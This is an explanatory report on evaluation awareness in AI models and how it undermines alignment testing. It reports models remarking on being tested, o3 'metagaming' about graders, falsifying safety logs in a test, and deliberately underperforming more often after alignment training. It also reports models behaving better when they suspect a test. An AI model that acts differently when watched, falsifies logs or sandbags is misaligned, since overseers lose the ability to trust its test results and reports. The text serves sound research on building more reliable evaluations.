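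Two outside groups found the same pattern in checkpoints from shortly before release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time without prompting, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When asked directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models, which suggests that the ability was not new and that training had made the model more likely to consider whether it was being tested. In Apollo's tests, 58% of responses clearly referred to being tested, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception in its main tests. But in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and Apollo couldn't rule out that this suspicion explained part of the good result.

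Anthropic then used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model and list the features that had become more active on misalignment tests. The top ten included features for fake or suspicious content and for fictional content. On one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise there.

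To find out whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected the results, Anthropic suppressed the activation directions associated with that suspicion. Some of these changes made misaligned behaviour more common. The model mostly became more willing to help with harmful requests or go along with leading scenarios, and it didn't start pursuing goals of its own. Even in the worst case, it was no more misaligned than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

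That is a reasonable reading, though suppressing a direction can change more than the belief it is supposed to represent. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives a different reason to think the improvement is real, which is that the model also improved in test situations that could easily occur in ordinary use and gave it no way of knowing they were tests. Anthropic also saw no large difference between its test results and the model's behaviour in early pilot use. This evidence makes it unlikely that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better only when it recognised a test, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement on the more contrived tests would carry over to real use.

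### Awareness without training on alignment tests

A model may remark more often that it is being tested even when it hasn't been trained on near-copies of the tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stretch of RL that taught its model o3 to do difficult tasks, before any safety training. None of those tasks were alignment tests, but the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability it made no such remarks, but it also thought more about how somebody might be grading or monitoring it. OpenAI calls this broader habit metagaming.

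In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming kept increasing while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and several measures of awareness rose during RL. Those measures didn't rise when OpenAI instead told the model that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

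Noticing a test doesn't always make a model behave well. In many of the tests, o3 kept misbehaving while it reasoned about graders. Alignment training afterwards had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

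On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI had faced a similar ambiguity in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which reports that training cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but that a better ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. OpenAI also cites an analysis of Sonnet 4.5 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as evidence that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment tests.

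Debugging may add to the problem when developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests, then train until the model does well on them. OpenAI points out that this could keep selecting for metagaming, because a model that attends to what is being monitored will do better. Tests built from incidents are still worth having, but training a model to pass them can reward attention to monitoring rather than better behaviour.

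### Awareness can also make a model look worse

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring of training and real use as a separate source of evidence from fixed tests. In one study behind that document, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Developers usually fear the opposite, that a model will look safer in tests than it is.

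The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers matched test and real cases only roughly, and attempts with the right guess may also have been easier in other ways. Still, the result means a team can't correct for awareness of being tested by simply lowering every score.

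### What Anthropic changed afterwards

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests. It also replaced training scenarios that resembled its misalignment tests with the advice about other people's dilemmas described earlier. The new model still remarked on being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5. But suppressing the internal activity related to being tested barely changed its misaligned behaviour, whereas doing so had sometimes increased such behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

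The change therefore seems to have made good behaviour depend less on suspecting a test. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the change. Some remarks about testing also remained after the suppression, so the model may still have suspected tests without saying so.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

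More realistic tests help, but a later model may recognise a scenario as a test even if an earlier one did not. A debugging team can at least look for signs of this awareness at every checkpoint. If the model fails less often but mentions being tested more often, the team should compare its behaviour in the tests with its behaviour in similar cases from monitored real use before concluding that the repair worked.

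### Held-out tests run once

A held-out test that the team runs only on the final checkpoint fully solves the problem of lucky selection. It also exposes training on near-copies if its cases differ enough from the training data. Cases from the same generator as the training scenarios don't differ enough, because the model has practised on that kind of case.

When the model fails the test, the team will want to repair it, and the test will then have guided the training. One answer is to divide the test into portions and use each once. Dividing 2,000 prompts into ten portions of 200 allows ten attempts, but at a 10% failure rate each score has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the full set.

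Another option is to reuse the whole test but tell the team only whether the model passed, and to stop at the first pass. The only information about the test that can then influence a new attempt is that the earlier ones failed. Five attempts can therefore make a lucky pass at most five times as likely as it would be with a single attempt. Dwork and colleagues use a more general version of this argument for a procedure that answers only yes or no.

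Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the test. If the models truly fail 10% of the time and the release limit is 7%, a single attempt on 200 prompts has about a 9% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is at most 46%. On 2,000 prompts, those chances fall below one in 100,000 and one in 20,000.

This protection lasts only while nobody on the repair team reads the failures. Because the team finds causes by reading failures, it needs one set of cases to learn from and another that it leaves alone. A large held-out set leaves fewer cases for debugging, which is hard to accept when realistic agent scenarios take a lot of work to write. Such a set is easiest to justify for failures that would stop a release. A held-out test also doesn't solve evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never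 seen the test.

### Outside tests of the final checkpoint

Outside testers bring scenarios the developer hasn't trained on and have less interest in a good score. They are most useful if they test the weights the company will release. Apollo's warning about an early Opus 4 checkpoint didn't show whether later training had fixed the problem. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave both outside groups late checkpoints, though on fairly short notice, and said it had found no significant differences between those checkpoints and the released model on the behaviour the groups studied. Rerunning the groups' own tests on the final weights would be stronger evidence. If a developer receives outside results early enough to change the training, those results can shape the model just as the developer's own test results do.

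Models may also recognize when outsiders are testing them, as Apollo's 58% shows. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where the models could sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell such scenarios from real use. UK AISI reports no sabotage by three Anthropic models, but warns that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success. Passing an outside test is better evidence than passing an internal one, but it doesn't rule out such a model.

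Access to records can matter as much as running tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. A staff survey was one weak point. The review concerned a different risk, but it shows that an outside group can challenge a developer's reasoning as well as its test scores.

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI provides more of the access that debugging requires. According to Zvi, a team of six will spend four months there with access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions. One of the claims it will assess is that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees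 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These terms leave OpenAI some control over the evidence, but they would still let an outsider find out whether a test had guided the training, which testing the final model can't reveal.

### Separate teams and a record of use

Inside a company, one group can repair the model while another runs the tests. The testers might report only "worse than the last checkpoint on unauthorised actions" and withhold the prompts and transcripts. That makes the repair team less likely to train on near-copies of the tests. Checkpoints can still be selected for passing them, since whoever chooses the checkpoint will look at the results. The two groups also tend to share assumptions about what misbehaviour looks like, and a repair team can guess a good deal about a test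 from its name. The separation also slows debugging, because the people who most need to see a failure can't. It therefore makes sense for a few release tests but not for all testing.

No evidence here measures how well such a separation works. Some safety researchers have asked for outside confirmation that Anthropic has stopped training against its alignment tests and that its release tests and repairs aren't closely linked. A company could let an auditor check who had access to each test and when.

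Disclosure takes much less effort. For each test, a developer can report how many checkpoints it ran the test on, how many times the results led to changes in training, whether anyone used the failures to write training data, and whether the published score comes from the final weights. This doesn't make an overused test reliable again, but it helps readers judge the score. A reader who would otherwise take "6% on 200 prompts" at face value can work out that the true rate may be nearer 10% after learning that the score was the best of twenty similar checkpoints. Anthropic helped readers in this way by noting the overlap between Sonnet 4.5's training and its test scenarios, so they knew which results to discount.

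For the coding assistant, the team could let everyone read the file-deletion failures and train on them. It could reserve a large set of cases about emails and databases for the release test, reveal only whether the model passed, and give an outside tester the final weights. The team would then report in the release notes how often it had used each test.
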